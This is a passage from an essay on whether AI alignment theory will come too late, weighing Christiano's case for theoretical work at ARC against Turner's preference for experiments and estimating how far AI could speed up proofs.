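The final objection is that theory will be finished too late. MIRI turned away from research largely for this reason. Working on theorems also takes time away from experiments with current models, and experiments give faster feedback. Turner welcomes the field's shift towards experiments and argues that, if scheming is unlikely, researchers can rely more on experiments to find problems as AI develops.

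Christiano concedes much of this. He thinks the large majority of alignment work should aim at scientific understanding, and only a little at fundamentally new methods. He also says that one of the main arguments against a project like ARC is that existing methods may be good enough in principle but fail because developers apply them badly. In that case, it would be better to help developers apply them well.

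Christiano argues for theory because the existing approaches could all fail together. Developers would then have months or years, not decades, to find something else, and would be busy with emergencies, so ideas worked out in advance would be valuable. He points to an essay he wrote in 2016, before transformers existed, which he considers a good description of AI in 2026. Turner's experience suggests instead that early theory can be about the wrong kind of system. Experimental work isn't guaranteed to avoid this problem either. One reader replied to Christiano that no alignment technique now in use has a real chance of working on much stronger systems.

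AI may also speed up theoretical work. An ARC researcher wrote that conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen since 2022, although this is an insider's impression. ARC is now hiring someone to automate as much of its technical work as possible. The gain depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. If researchers spend half of a project choosing a statement and half proving it, and AI makes the proving 100 times faster, the project still takes 50.5% as long as before.

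Faster proofs can also help with choosing, since researchers can quickly test whether a wording fails. For example, Claude's counterexample with two coins ruled out a stricter version of the natural latents conjecture. If half of the choosing is such testing, and it also becomes 100 times faster, the project takes about 26% of the original time.

Researchers spend nearly all the remaining time judging which statements matter, and AI has so far helped less with that. Lorell's machine-written proof settled the natural latents question but was too hard to read to help researchers decide what to ask next. Christiano warns that conceptual research by AI systems may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term.
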